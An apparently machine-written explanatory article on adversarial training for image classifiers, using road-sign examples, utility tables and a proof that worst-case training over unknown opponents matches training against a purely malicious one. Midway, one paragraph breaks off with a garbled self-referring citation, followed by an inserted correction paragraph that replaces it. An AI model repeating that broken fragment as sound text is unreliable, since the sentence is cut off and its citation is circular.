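# Robustness to the worst case and robustness to a known opponent in adversarial learning

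## Adversarial training and the opponent it assumes

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier better at withstanding adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to cause a mistake. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. The camera system of a car, for example, takes a photograph of a road sign and outputs "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 45". Ordinary training adjusts the classifier until it labels a large collection of example photographs correctly. Before each adjustment, adversarial training slightly alters the photographs in whatever way does most to make the current classifier fail. It then adjusts the classifier to label the altered photographs correctly.

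Adversarial training assumes an opponent who changes inputs after seeing the classifier. The learner (whoever trains the classifier) may know that the opponent wants to cause errors of any kind, or may not know what the opponent wants and so prepare for the most harmful aim the opponent could have. The training procedure is the same in both cases, but the learner has different reasons for using it and should respond differently to new information about the opponent.

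Road signs are a common test case. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti, so that a classifier they had built would output "Speed Limit 45". The attack worked on every laboratory image and on 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. Commercial cars have proved much harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks that hide a sign from the camera on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and succeeded every time in the other two. One likely cause is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack has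 to work throughout the approach. A road-sign classifier on its own is therefore a simplification, but a useful one for the definitions.

### Errors and allowed changes

Write $x$ for an input, here a photograph in the form of a long list of numbers, and $y$ for its label, the sign that is really there. The classifier is a function $f$, and $f(x)$ is the label it outputs. The 0-1 loss is the plainest measure of failure: it equals 1 if $f(x)$ differs from $y$ and 0 if they agree. Its average over all the photographs that the camera will take is the expected error,

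$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. A classifier with an expected error of 0.05 mislabels one photograph in twenty. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs, or clean accuracy, is 95%.

The perturbation set, $\Delta$, contains every change $\delta$ that the opponent can make to an input, turning $x$ into $x+\delta$. A digital photograph records the strength of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A standard choice of $\Delta$ lets each of these values move by at most 8/255, or eight steps, up or down. Such changes are hard to see. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 positions, the opponent has about $10^{3780}$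 altered versions to choose from. The set also includes $\delta=0$, which leaves the input unchanged.

Eykholt's stickers fall outside this set because they change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. Researchers use the limit of 8/255 for a more practical reason. A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign when each pixel value shifts by at most eight steps, so they can test a classifier on altered images without paying anyone to relabel them. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a survey of the field, Goodfellow (2018) called this setting a toy game that is valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but is a poor model of real attacks. $\Delta$ describes only what the opponent can do, and the training objective implicitly determines what the opponent wants.

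### The training objective

Adversarial training looks for the classifier that solves

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

In the formula, the maximum for a single photograph is 1 if at least one allowed change produces a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages this value over photographs, and the minimization selects the classifier with the lowest average.

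Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten photographs correctly, but for six of those nine, some change within 8/255 would flip the label. Its ordinary error is 0.1 (90% clean accuracy), but its adversarial error is 0.7 (30% adversarial accuracy), because those six now count as errors along with the one it already mislabeled. Since $\Delta$ includes the zero perturbation, a classifier's adversarial error is never below its ordinary error. Enlarging $\Delta$ can never lower the adversarial error. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves the corresponding result for decisions in general: the value that a decision guarantees cannot rise as the adversary's range of perturbations grows.

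Nobody can try $10^{3780}$ changes, so training relies on an approximation that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard. It replaces the 0-1 loss with a smooth surrogate loss, which rises gradually as the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this surrogate loss and pulls back any pixel that went past the limit. After several steps (ten in the variant that *SORA* (2026) describes), the procedure adjusts the classifier on the altered image and starts again.

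The maximum is inside the minimum in the formula, so the learner moves first. It commits to a classifier, and the opponent then sees the classifier and picks a change for each photograph separately. Game theorists call a contest with this order a Stackelberg game. Goodfellow explains that the reverse order would be far easier for the learner. If attackers had to commit first, the defender could train on their attacks and would usually win. His example is the text CAPTCHA, an image of distorted letters that websites used to block programs. The CAPTCHA designers were the ones trying to fool the software, and they had to move first. Software has been able to defeat such tests since 2013. A car maker is in the harder position because it ships its classifier first, and anyone who wants to fool it with stickers can then study it for as long as they like.

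### What the opponent wants

The objective above assumes an opponent who wants the classifier to make errors, since the opponent picks $\delta$ to maximise the 0-1 loss. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2025) makes the opponent's aim explicit as a utility table $u(y,y')$. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the opponent's gain when an input with true label $y$ receives the label $y'$. In the three examples below, each row is the sign on the road and each column is the label that the classifier outputs.

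The adversarial utility pays for every error:

| True sign | "Stop" | "Yield" | "Speed limit 45" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yield | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed limit 45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A stop-to-yield utility pays only when a stop sign passes for a yield sign. It might belong to someone who wants cars to roll through a particular junction:

| True sign | "Stop" | "Yield" | "Speed limit 45" |
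|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed limit 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

And a zero utility pays for nothing. Its owner could alter signs but has no reason to:

| True sign | "Stop" | "Yield" | "Speed limit 45" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed limit 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given a classifier, an opponent with utility $u$ plays a best response, the allowed change that brings in the most:

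$$\delta_u(x,y;f)\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The learner's expected error against that opponent is $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_u(x,y;f))\neq y\}\big]$. The opponent's utility affects this error only through the choice of $\delta$. The learner counts every wrong label as one error, regardless of its value to the opponent.

Three photographs of stop signs show how much depends on the table. The classifier labels all three correctly when nobody interferes, but the labels that an allowed change can produce differ from one photograph to the next.

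| Labels within the opponent's reach | Adversarial utility | Stop-to-yield utility | Zero utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" only | correct | correct | correct |
| "Stop", "speed limit 45" | error | correct | correct |
| "Stop", "speed limit 45", "yield" | error | error | correct |

The same classifier, facing the same perturbation set, has an error of two thirds, one third or zero depending on who alters the signs. The table is based on the assumption that an opponent with nothing to gain leaves the photograph alone. This matters in the middle row, where an opponent with the stop-to-yield utility gains nothing from any change. By the definition, every change there is a best response, including the ones that produce "speed limit 45". Without the assumption, even an opponent whose utility is always zero might cause two errors out of three through carelessness.

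The adversarial utility does not have this difficulty. Its entries match those of the 0-1 loss, so an opponent who maximises it also maximises the learner's error. Adversarial training minimises the expected error against that opponent.

Security researchers had long drawn a coarser version of this distinction. As Eykholt and colleagues define the terms, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one label the attacker chose in advance. Their stickers were a targeted attack meant to produce the label "Speed Limit 45". A utility table can represent both kinds of attack and many cases between them, such as an opponent who gains 1 from "Yield" and 0.4 from "Speed Limit 45".

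### Zero-sum and general-sum games

A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses. The game between a learner who minimises errors and an opponent with the adversarial utility is zero-sum, because each error lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 1. A general-sum game need not have this property. For example, when the opponent has the stop-to-yield utility, misclassifying a yield sign as a speed limit sign lowers the learner's payoff but doesn't change the opponent's.

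Goodfellow warned in 2018 against assuming that every adversarial setting is zero-sum. Someone trying to enter a secure building by fooling its face recognition system gets in only if the system identifies them as a person with access, so other misidentifications don't help them.

The two sides' interests can partly coincide. In strategic classification, a neighbouring field that grew out of economics, the people being classified alter their own inputs. Vorobeychik's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of college applicants who pay for test preparation to get past an admissions algorithm. An applicant gains from the label "admit" whether or not it is correct, so every entry in the "admit" column of the utility table is 1. If the algorithm would wrongly reject a qualified applicant, that applicant's best response corrects the mistake and reduces the learner's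 error.

### One objective, two readings

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (posted June 2024, published at ICLR 2025) describe two ways to understand the adversarial training objective. On the known-utility reading, the learner faces one opponent and knows that it has the adversarial utility. On the unknown-opponent reading, the learner knows only that the opponent's utility lies in an uncertainty set $U$, and trains against the most harmful utility in $U$. If $U$ contains every possible utility table, this is again adversarial training.

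The unknown-opponent reading involves no probabilities. The learner does not hold, say, that one opponent in five wants stop signs to pass for yield signs. Economists call ignorance of this sort Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to risk, where the odds are available. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies such uncertainty among the people whom a classifier judges, credits *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*|

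[Correction: the last paragraph above contains a faulty marker and breaks off. The paragraph below replaces it.]

Under the unknown-opponent reading, the learner assigns no probabilities to the opponent's possible goals. It does not assume, for example, that one opponent in five wants stop signs to be classified as yield signs. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where the probabilities are known. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) brings such uncertainty into strategic classification and credits Ehrenberg and colleagues with using worst-case reasoning to connect that field with adversarial training.

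The choice of reading matters because protection against every error reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that adversarially trained models were less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images across four standard benchmarks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. It cites the explanation that some features of an image help to predict the label but change under tiny perturbations, so a classifier that has to withstand those perturbations cannot rely on them. Most signs that a car passes carry no stickers, so the model loses accuracy on nearly every photograph to gain protection on a few. In one of Goodfellow's comparisons, a defended model became the better choice only if at least 7.1% of its inputs were adversarial.

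Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that assuming pure malice makes training needlessly conservative, and the two readings differ on when the conservatism is needless. On the known-utility reading, adversarial training rests on a factual claim about the opponent, and a learner with no evidence for that claim has no good reason to train so conservatively. On the unknown-opponent reading, the lack of evidence is the reason to train that way. If the learner then finds out that the only people tampering with signs want "stop" to become "yield", the known-utility reading was wrong about the opponent, while the unknown-opponent reading still holds with a smaller set $U$.

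Vorobeychik had doubted that the opponent's exact aim matters so much. He wrote that maximal error is only a proxy for what attackers want, but that it has served the field well, and that adversarial training works with altered inputs from any source, including a model of how human attackers behave. He is right about the algorithm, but its flexibility also helps those who think the exact aim matters, because a learner can put an opponent's best response under a different utility into the same training loop without changing anything else. His defence of the proxy is weaker because it ignores the accuracy a learner loses by guarding against errors that no opponent wants.

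## The two readings and the proof that they agree

Ehrenberg and colleagues write each reading as a minimisation problem. As a shorthand for both, let $L_u(f)$ be the learner's expected error against an opponent with utility $u$:

$$L_u(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_u(x,y;f))\neq y\}\big].$$

On the known-utility reading, the learner believes that the opponent has the adversarial utility, $u_{\mathrm{adv}}(y,y')=\mathbf{1}\{y'\neq y\}$, and solves

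$$\min_f\; L_{u_{\mathrm{adv}}}(f).$$

On the unknown-opponent reading, the learner rules out no utility at all. The universal set $\Lambda$ contains every utility table with entries between 0 and 1, and the learner solves

$$\min_f\;\max_{u\in\Lambda}\; L_u(f).$$

For each candidate classifier, this learner finds the utility that would lead an opponent to cause the most errors and records that error rate. It then picks the classifier with the lowest recorded rate. Restricting the utility's entries to the range from 0 to 1 excludes no opponent, because any table of finite numbers can be shifted and rescaled into that range without changing the opponent's best responses.

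The learner cannot solve the unknown-opponent problem by checking every table in $\Lambda$, because $\Lambda$ is infinite. A classifier with ten labels can make 90 kinds of error, so even if the learner considered only tables of zeros and ones that assign zero to correct labels, it would have $2^{90}$ tables, or about $10^{27}$, to check for every candidate classifier. The proof below makes this search unnecessary by identifying a worst table in advance.

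### The proof

Fix a classifier $f$ and a photograph $x$ with true label $y$. Write

$$m(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

for the most damage that any allowed change can do to this photograph, which is the inner maximum of the adversarial training objective. No utility appears in it.

1. Take any utility $u$ in $\Lambda$. Its owner's best response $\delta_u$ is one of the changes in $\Delta$, and one member of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the set. So $\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_u)\neq y\}\le m(x,y)$. Call this the feasibility bound.

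2. An opponent with the adversarial utility picks the change that maximises $u_{\mathrm{adv}}(y,f(x+\delta))$. By definition this is the same number as $\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$, so this opponent reaches the bound: $\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_{u_{\mathrm{adv}}})\neq y\}=m(x,y)$.

3. Averaging over photographs preserves both relations. For every $u$ in $\Lambda$, therefore, $L_u(f)\le\mathbb{E}[m(x,y)]=L_{u_{\mathrm{adv}}}(f)$.

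4. The adversarial utility is itself a member of $\Lambda$, so the maximum over $\Lambda$ cannot be smaller than $L_{u_{\mathrm{adv}}}(f)$. Hence

$$\max_{u\in\Lambda}L_u(f)=L_{u_{\mathrm{adv}}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The expression on the right is the adversarial training objective. Since $f$ could have been any classifier, the two readings give every classifier the same score. The lowest score, the classifiers that achieve it, and the full ranking of classifiers are therefore the same under both readings.

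The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the photographs, so it holds for a finite training set as well as for every photograph the camera will ever take. It also holds for stickers as well as for changes of 8/255 per pixel, and the classifier need not be a neural network. If several changes tie as best responses, the proof still holds because they all lie in $\Delta$.

A learner could also assume a different opponent for each photograph of a road sign, which moves the maximum over $\Lambda$ inside the average. With the universal set this changes nothing, because an opponent with the adversarial utility already does the most harm possible on each photograph separately.

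Mądry and colleagues had used the feasibility bound, without utilities, in 2017. They specified which changes an attacker could make and noted that a classifier with a small adversarial loss resists all of them. Their best classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. If no better attack exists, the bound caps its error at 54% against any opponent limited to the same changes, whatever that opponent wants. Goodfellow cautions that accuracy measured this way is usually an upper bound because a smarter attack could lower it, in which case the 54% cap would no longer hold.

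### Comparing utilities entry by entry

Ehrenberg and colleagues give a different reason for the equivalence. They argue that $u(y,y')\le u_{\mathrm{adv}}(y,y')$ for every table $u$ in $\Lambda$ and every pair of labels. This is true for wrong labels, where the adversarial utility is 1, the maximum, but it can fail for correct labels, where the adversarial utility is 0 and a table in $\Lambda$ can have any value up to 1.

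Suppose a maintenance worker cleans road signs and wants the camera to read all of them correctly. Her table has ones on the diagonal, where the output matches the true sign, and zeros everywhere else. With three kinds of sign, it exceeds the adversarial utility in three entries. She does not threaten the learner and may even correct some mistakes. The feasibility bound already covers her, because if the changes she can make lie in $\Delta$, they cannot cause more errors than the worst change in $\Delta$.

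So Ehrenberg and colleagues reach the right conclusion, but the reason they give covers only tables with zeros on the diagonal. They do impose that condition on a later formula, and they discuss opponents who may correct the classifier's errors in an appendix.

Larger entries don't always mean more harm, either. Suppose one opponent gains 0.5 when the classifier labels a stop sign "yield" and nothing from any other label. A second opponent also gains 0.5 from "yield", but gains 1 when the classifier labels the stop sign correctly. Every entry in the second opponent's table is at least as large as in the first's, but the second opponent leaves a correctly classified stop sign alone. The first opponent gets it classified as "yield" whenever an allowed change can do so.

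Even with zeros on the diagonal, the entrywise comparison isn't needed. Let $\hat y=f(x+\delta_u)$ be the label that the classifier outputs after the opponent's change. Then

$$u(y,\hat y)\;\le\;u_{\mathrm{adv}}(y,\hat y)\;\le\;m(x,y).$$

The middle term is the learner's loss. The proof requires only the right-hand inequality, which is the feasibility bound. The left-hand inequality concerns the opponent's gain, which is not part of the learner's objective.

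### Other utilities that do as much harm

The adversarial utility is one of many worst utilities. An opponent who gains 1 when a stop sign passes for a speed limit sign and 0.01 from any other error has a strong favourite but still prefers any error to none. Whenever an allowed change can produce a wrong label, this opponent's best response produces one, so the learner's loss on each photograph is again $m(x,y)$. The same is true for every table with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. The diagonal doesn't have to be zero, provided that every wrong label in a row gives the opponent more than the correct one. Ehrenberg and colleagues note a closely related result in an appendix. Against a fixed classifier, an opponent whose table has fractional entries does as much harm as one with the matching table of zeros and ones.

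Under the known-utility reading, the learner therefore has to assume only that the opponent prefers every error to a correct label, not that the opponent values all errors equally, as the adversarial table suggests. Even this weaker assumption is strong, and it is false for Goodfellow's intruder at the face recognition system.

### Three classifiers and ten stop signs

Suppose a car maker has ten photographs of stop signs and three classifiers to choose from. All three label every unaltered photograph correctly, so a test of clean accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. They differ in what an opponent can do to them:

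| Classifier | Photographs that can become only "yield" | Photographs that can become only "speed limit 45" | Photographs that always stay "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Now let three opponents try. One has the adversarial utility, one gains only from "yield", and one gains only from "speed limit 45". As before, an opponent with nothing to gain from a photograph leaves it alone. The learner's expected error is then:

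| Classifier | Adversarial opponent | Yield-seeking opponent | Speed-seeking opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner with the known-utility reading looks only at the adversarial column and picks A.

A learner with the unknown-opponent reading has to find the highest error in each row over every utility in $\Lambda$, including those without a column here. These photographs all show stop signs, so only the "stop" row of a utility table has any effect. The classifier already outputs "stop" for each of them, so an opponent will make a change only if the new label has higher utility than "stop". "Yield" may or may not have higher utility, and the same is true of "speed limit 45", so there are four kinds of opponent. If both labels have higher utility, the opponent causes the errors in the adversarial column, and if only one does,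 the errors in the matching column. If neither does, as with the maintenance worker, the opponent causes no errors. The highest errors are therefore 0.4 for A and 0.5 for each of the others, so this learner picks A too.

A is not the best choice against every opponent. B makes no errors if the opponent wants only "yield", and C makes none if the opponent wants only "speed limit 45". The statistician Abraham Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, called a strategy admissible if no other does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. All three classifiers are admissible, so choosing among them requires a premise beyond the table of errors. In the known-utility reading, that premise is a belief about the opponent; in the unknown-opponent reading, it is a decision to judge each classifier by its worst case.

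### What "operationally equivalent" means

Ehrenberg and colleagues call the two readings "operationally" equivalent, and the proof supports this. Both learners solve the same training problem and install classifier A, so an engineer who later inspected the car could not tell which reading its maker had in mind.

The two learners do interpret the figure of 0.4 differently. Under the known-utility reading, it is a prediction that the car will misread four of these ten signs if the opponent attacks them. Under the unknown-opponent reading, it is an upper limit, so the car might misread four signs, two or none. If the car misreads only two, the first learner was wrong about the opponent, but the result is consistent with the second learner's limit.

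Game theorists make the same distinction. The course slides *Maxmin Strategies*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, define a maxmin strategy as one that maximizes a player's worst possible payoff. They give two reasons for playing it. The player may be conservative and want the best guarantee, or may be "paranoid" and believe that everyone else is out to do harm. The definition uses only the player's own payoffs, so the other players' payoffs don't affect which strategy it selects, and the feasibility bound works for the same reason.

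In Wald's theory, a statistician chooses a procedure for drawing conclusions from data, and "Nature" chooses the true probabilities behind the data. The statistician wants to minimize the risk, meaning the expected loss. Wald matched each part of this situation to a zero-sum game and found that the analogy broke down in one place, since Nature can hardly be said to want the statistician to fail. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did. His only justification was that the statistician does not know what Nature has chosen, and the unknown-opponent reading likewise relies only on ignorance.

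The case for caution is somewhat stronger with road signs than in Wald's game, where each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. An opponent who alters a sign has seen the classifier and acts deliberately, and the learner is unsure only of the opponent's goal.

Some recent work uses the adversary only as a mathematical device. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* considers a doctor who must choose a treatment when a measurement such as a cholesterol reading may vary. It models this as a game in which an adversary picks the most damaging value within a set range, but it does not assume that anyone is working against the doctor. The feasibility bound still holds when there is no real opponent. Rain or dirt on a road sign has no utility and no best response, but if its effect on the photograph lies in $\Delta$, it cannot do more damage than the worst change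 in $\Delta$.

However, ignorance justifies minimising the worst case only if the learner also values a guarantee enough to accept lower accuracy elsewhere. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* makes a similar assumption about people facing a classifier. If a firm announces that its coding interview will cover one of two topics, applicants who want to be sure of passing prepare for both, while those who would rather rely on favourable odds might prepare for only one. The paper models the cautious applicants, on the grounds that they are willing to put in the extra effort.

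The two readings also call for different checks on a finished classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes two motives, defending a system against an adversary who will attack it and measuring its worst-case robustness, and argues that the motive should shape the evaluation. It contrasts a spam detector whose attacker cannot directly access the model with the vision system of a self-driving car. By the same logic, someone who justifies adversarial training on the known-utility reading needs evidence about who the opponent is and what that opponent wants, while a justification on the unknown-opponent reading depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for damaging changes.

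### New evidence about the opponent

If the car maker learns for certain that the only person tampering with signs wants "stop" to become "yield", both readings lead to classifier B, which this opponent cannot exploit. The known-utility learner has to give up a belief before it chooses B, while the unknown-opponent learner applies its original rule to a smaller set of utilities.

Evidence about the opponent will often shrink the set of possible utilities without changing the classifier. If the car maker learns only that the opponent likes "yield" best, the set still includes opponents who gain a little from every other error, and these do as much harm as the adversarial utility. The worst case can change only once the evidence rules out all opponents who prefer every error to a correct label. Proof that the opponent is purely malicious also leaves the training problem unchanged, because it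 confirms the known-utility learner's belief and reduces the other learner's set to utilities that do the maximum harm, so both keep A.

Discarding utilities is also risky because the guarantee covers only those that remain in the set, as Ehrenberg and colleagues point out in an appendix. A learner who discards the opponent's true utility loses the protection. Another appendix discusses inferring an opponent's utility from past attacks. Those attacks are a sensible source of evidence, but they depend on which classifier was in use at the time.

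Suppose the car maker has been running B. No allowed change can make B output "yield", so every successful attack in the records produced "speed limit 45". The records would look the same whether the opponent wants only that label or any error. If the car maker concludes that the opponent is speed-seeking and switches to C, the error falls from 0.5 to zero if the conclusion is right. If it is wrong, the error stays at 0.5, and the misread signs now come out as "yield". Running A would have distinguished the two opponents, because one who wants any error would turn two of A's photographs into "yield", while a speed-seeking opponent would leave those two alone.

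## What the equivalence depends on

Goodfellow recommends defining a game by specifying which actions are available to the attacker and the defender and how each values the possible outcomes. The unknown-opponent learner is unsure about only one of these four items, the attacker's utility. The proof that the two readings agree treats the other three as fixed. In particular, it assumes that every opponent has the same perturbation set and that every wrong label counts as one error. If either assumption fails, the adversarial utility may not be the worst one. The proof needs no assumption about how opponents behave when they are indifferent or make mistakes, but that behavior determines how much a learner gains by ruling out some utilities.

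### Opponents with different abilities

Ehrenberg and colleagues let opponents differ in their goals but not in their abilities. Real opponents may differ in both. For example, someone with a spray can and someone who has hacked the camera's software can make quite different changes to a photograph.

The proof still works when one opponent's perturbation set contains the other's, with the larger set as $\Delta$. For example, an opponent that can move each colour value by up to 8/255 can do everything that an opponent limited to 4/255 can.

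The result can fail when neither opponent's set of allowed changes contains the other's. For example, suppose one opponent can change each value by at most 8/255, while another can make any change whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most 0.5. In a photograph with 3,072 colour values, the first opponent can change every value by 8/255, which gives a length of 1.74 and exceeds the second opponent's limit. The second opponent can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the first opponent can.

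One classifier might use a single colour value and change its label if that value moves by 0.2. Another might use the average of all 3,072 values and change its label if the average moves by 0.02.

| Classifier | Opponent limited to 8/255 per value | Opponent limited to length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | correct | error |
| Average | error | correct |

The opponent limited to 8/255 per value can move the average by 0.031, while the other can move it by 0.009. The classifier therefore determines which opponent is worse, even though both try to cause errors of any kind.

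Sometimes no classifier can withstand two kinds of opponent at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied artificial data in which one feature carries a strong signal about the label and many others each carry a faint one. A classifier that uses the strong feature withstands small changes to every feature but fails if the opponent concentrates the change on the strong one. The reverse is true of a classifier that adds up the faint features. They proved that if one opponent is limited in how much it can change each feature and another in the sum of all its changes, every classifier's average error against the two is at least one half, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

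A cautious learner can train on the union of the sets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) does this by taking the inner maximum over every change that any of the opponents could make. This is safe but can be more pessimistic than the unknown-opponent reading requires. Suppose one opponent can flip three photographs out of ten and another can flip three different ones. The error is 0.3 against either opponent, but the worst case over the union is 0.6. With a shared perturbation set, it made no difference whether the learner assumed one opponent throughout or a different one for each photograph, but here the second assumption doubles the worst-case error.

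The union is the right set if a single opponent might have both abilities, although it may still be too small. Tramèr and Boneh prove that an opponent who combines a weaker rotation of the image with weaker pixel noise can do more harm than one who can use only one of them at full strength.

### Errors that cost different amounts

A car maker may well consider it worse to read a stop sign as "speed limit 45" than as "yield", because a yield sign makes the car slow down. Let the first error have a loss of 10 and the second a loss of 1. If an opponent can turn four of ten stop signs into either label, an opponent with the adversarial utility is indifferent between the two errors, so the average loss could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. An opponent who wants the car to speed always chooses the first error, which gives an average loss of 4. The adversarial utility is then no longer certain to be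 the worst in $\Lambda$.

The remedy is to match the utility to the cost. Write $c(y,y')$ for the cost of reading sign $y$ as $y'$, with zero for a correct label, and set $u=c/10$ so that the entries stay between 0 and 1. This opponent gains 1 from "speed limit 45" and 0.1 from "yield", and its best response does the most costly damage available. The four steps of the proof then give

$$\max_{u\in\Lambda}\mathbb{E}\big[c(y,f(x+\delta_u))\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}c(y,f(x+\delta))\Big].$$

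The match only has to hold for the order of the labels within each row of the table, because an opponent cannot change which sign is really there.

The two readings therefore agree again, but on a different training problem. Classifier A let an opponent turn two stop signs into "yield" and two into "speed limit 45", B let five become "speed limit 45", and C let five become "yield". Their worst average weighted losses are 2.2, 5 and 0.5. Adversarial training with the 0-1 loss picks A, which allows the fewest errors, but a learner who wants to minimize the weighted loss should pick C.

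*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) trains classifiers with a cost table of this kind. One example is malware detection, where labelling a malicious program harmless is worse than the reverse. The table resembles a utility table but describes harm to the classifier's user, whereas Ehrenberg and colleagues vary the opponent's gains and keep the learner's 0-1 loss. For graded costs, Zhang and Evans add up the costs of all the wrong labels they cannot rule out for an input. A stop sign that an opponent could get classified as either wrong label would count as 11, although the opponent can produce only one label at a time, so the cost is at most 10. Their measure is therefore an upper limit on the damage in the game described here. Smooth surrogate losses create another mismatch, between what the opponent maximises in training and the learner's actual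 objective.

### What an indifferent opponent does

The examples so far assume that an opponent with nothing to gain leaves the photograph alone. But under the definition of a best response, such an opponent may make any change in $\Delta$.

The same gap appears throughout the theory of Stackelberg games, in which the learner is the leader and the opponent is the follower. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, sets out the two usual conventions. Under the optimistic convention, a follower with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the leader. Under the pessimistic convention, the follower picks the worst. If $B_u$ is the set of best responses for a given photograph and classifier, the two conventions give the errors

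$$L_u^{\mathrm{opt}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in B_u}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big],\qquad L_u^{\mathrm{pes}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B_u}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

Ehrenberg and colleagues define the response of an opponent with zero utility as no change, $\delta_0=0$, which makes training against this opponent the same as ordinary training. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) had made a similar choice in *Strategic Classification* for people who can alter their own data. They assume that a person who is indifferent between altering the data and leaving it unchanged will leave it unchanged.

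The choice can change the error a great deal. Take the earlier classifier, with an ordinary error of 0.1 and an adversarial error of 0.7 on ten photographs, and suppose that an opponent could also change the one photograph it mislabels so that the classifier labels it correctly. If the opponent has the zero utility, the classifier's error is 0.1 when the opponent does nothing, 0 under the optimistic convention and 0.7 under the pessimistic one.

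Under the pessimistic convention, $L_u^{\mathrm{pes}}(f)$ equals the adversarial error for every utility table with zeros on the diagonal. If some label within reach has positive utility for the opponent, that label is wrong, and the opponent causes an error. If no label within reach does, all changes tie at zero, and the opponent makes the most harmful one, which causes an error whenever an allowed change can. A yield-seeking opponent is then as dangerous as one who wants any error, so the learner gains nothing from knowing which errors the opponent wants. That knowledge can help only if we assume that an opponent who cannot cause the errors it wants causes no others.

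*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) reviews game theorists' general argument for not worrying about ties. For almost all payoff tables, the leader can come as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff, even if ties are broken against it, by adjusting its strategy until the follower strictly prefers the desired response. The argument doesn't carry over to the road signs, because "almost all" refers to payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, where exact ties between entries practically never occur. A table of zeros and ones is full of ties, and no small adjustment to the classifier will make a yield-seeking opponent prefer "stop" to "speed limit 45". The paper also notes that ties cannot hurt the leader in a zero-sum game, which is why the adversarial utility never needed a tie-breaking convention.

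A more practical defence of the do-nothing rule is that tampering takes effort, and even a little effort is enough to deter an opponent from making a pointless change. This is plausible for someone who has to climb a ladder to put up stickers, but less so for a program that has already computed an attack and can submit it with no further effort.

Ehrenberg and colleagues themselves depart from the rule in an appendix. There the opponent tries its preferred labels in turn and, if none works, submits its failed attempt at the favourite. A failed attempt at "yield" might still produce "speed limit 45". They also trained a network against an opponent that resorts to an adversarial attack if it fails, which amounts to the pessimistic convention. Under the 0-1 loss, training against this opponent is exactly adversarial training. For one utility on CIFAR-10, the network reached 82.4% clean accuracy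 and 43.2% adversarial accuracy, compared with 81.7% and 47.9% for ordinary adversarial training. Since the two objectives are identical, the differences must come from approximations and chance in training.

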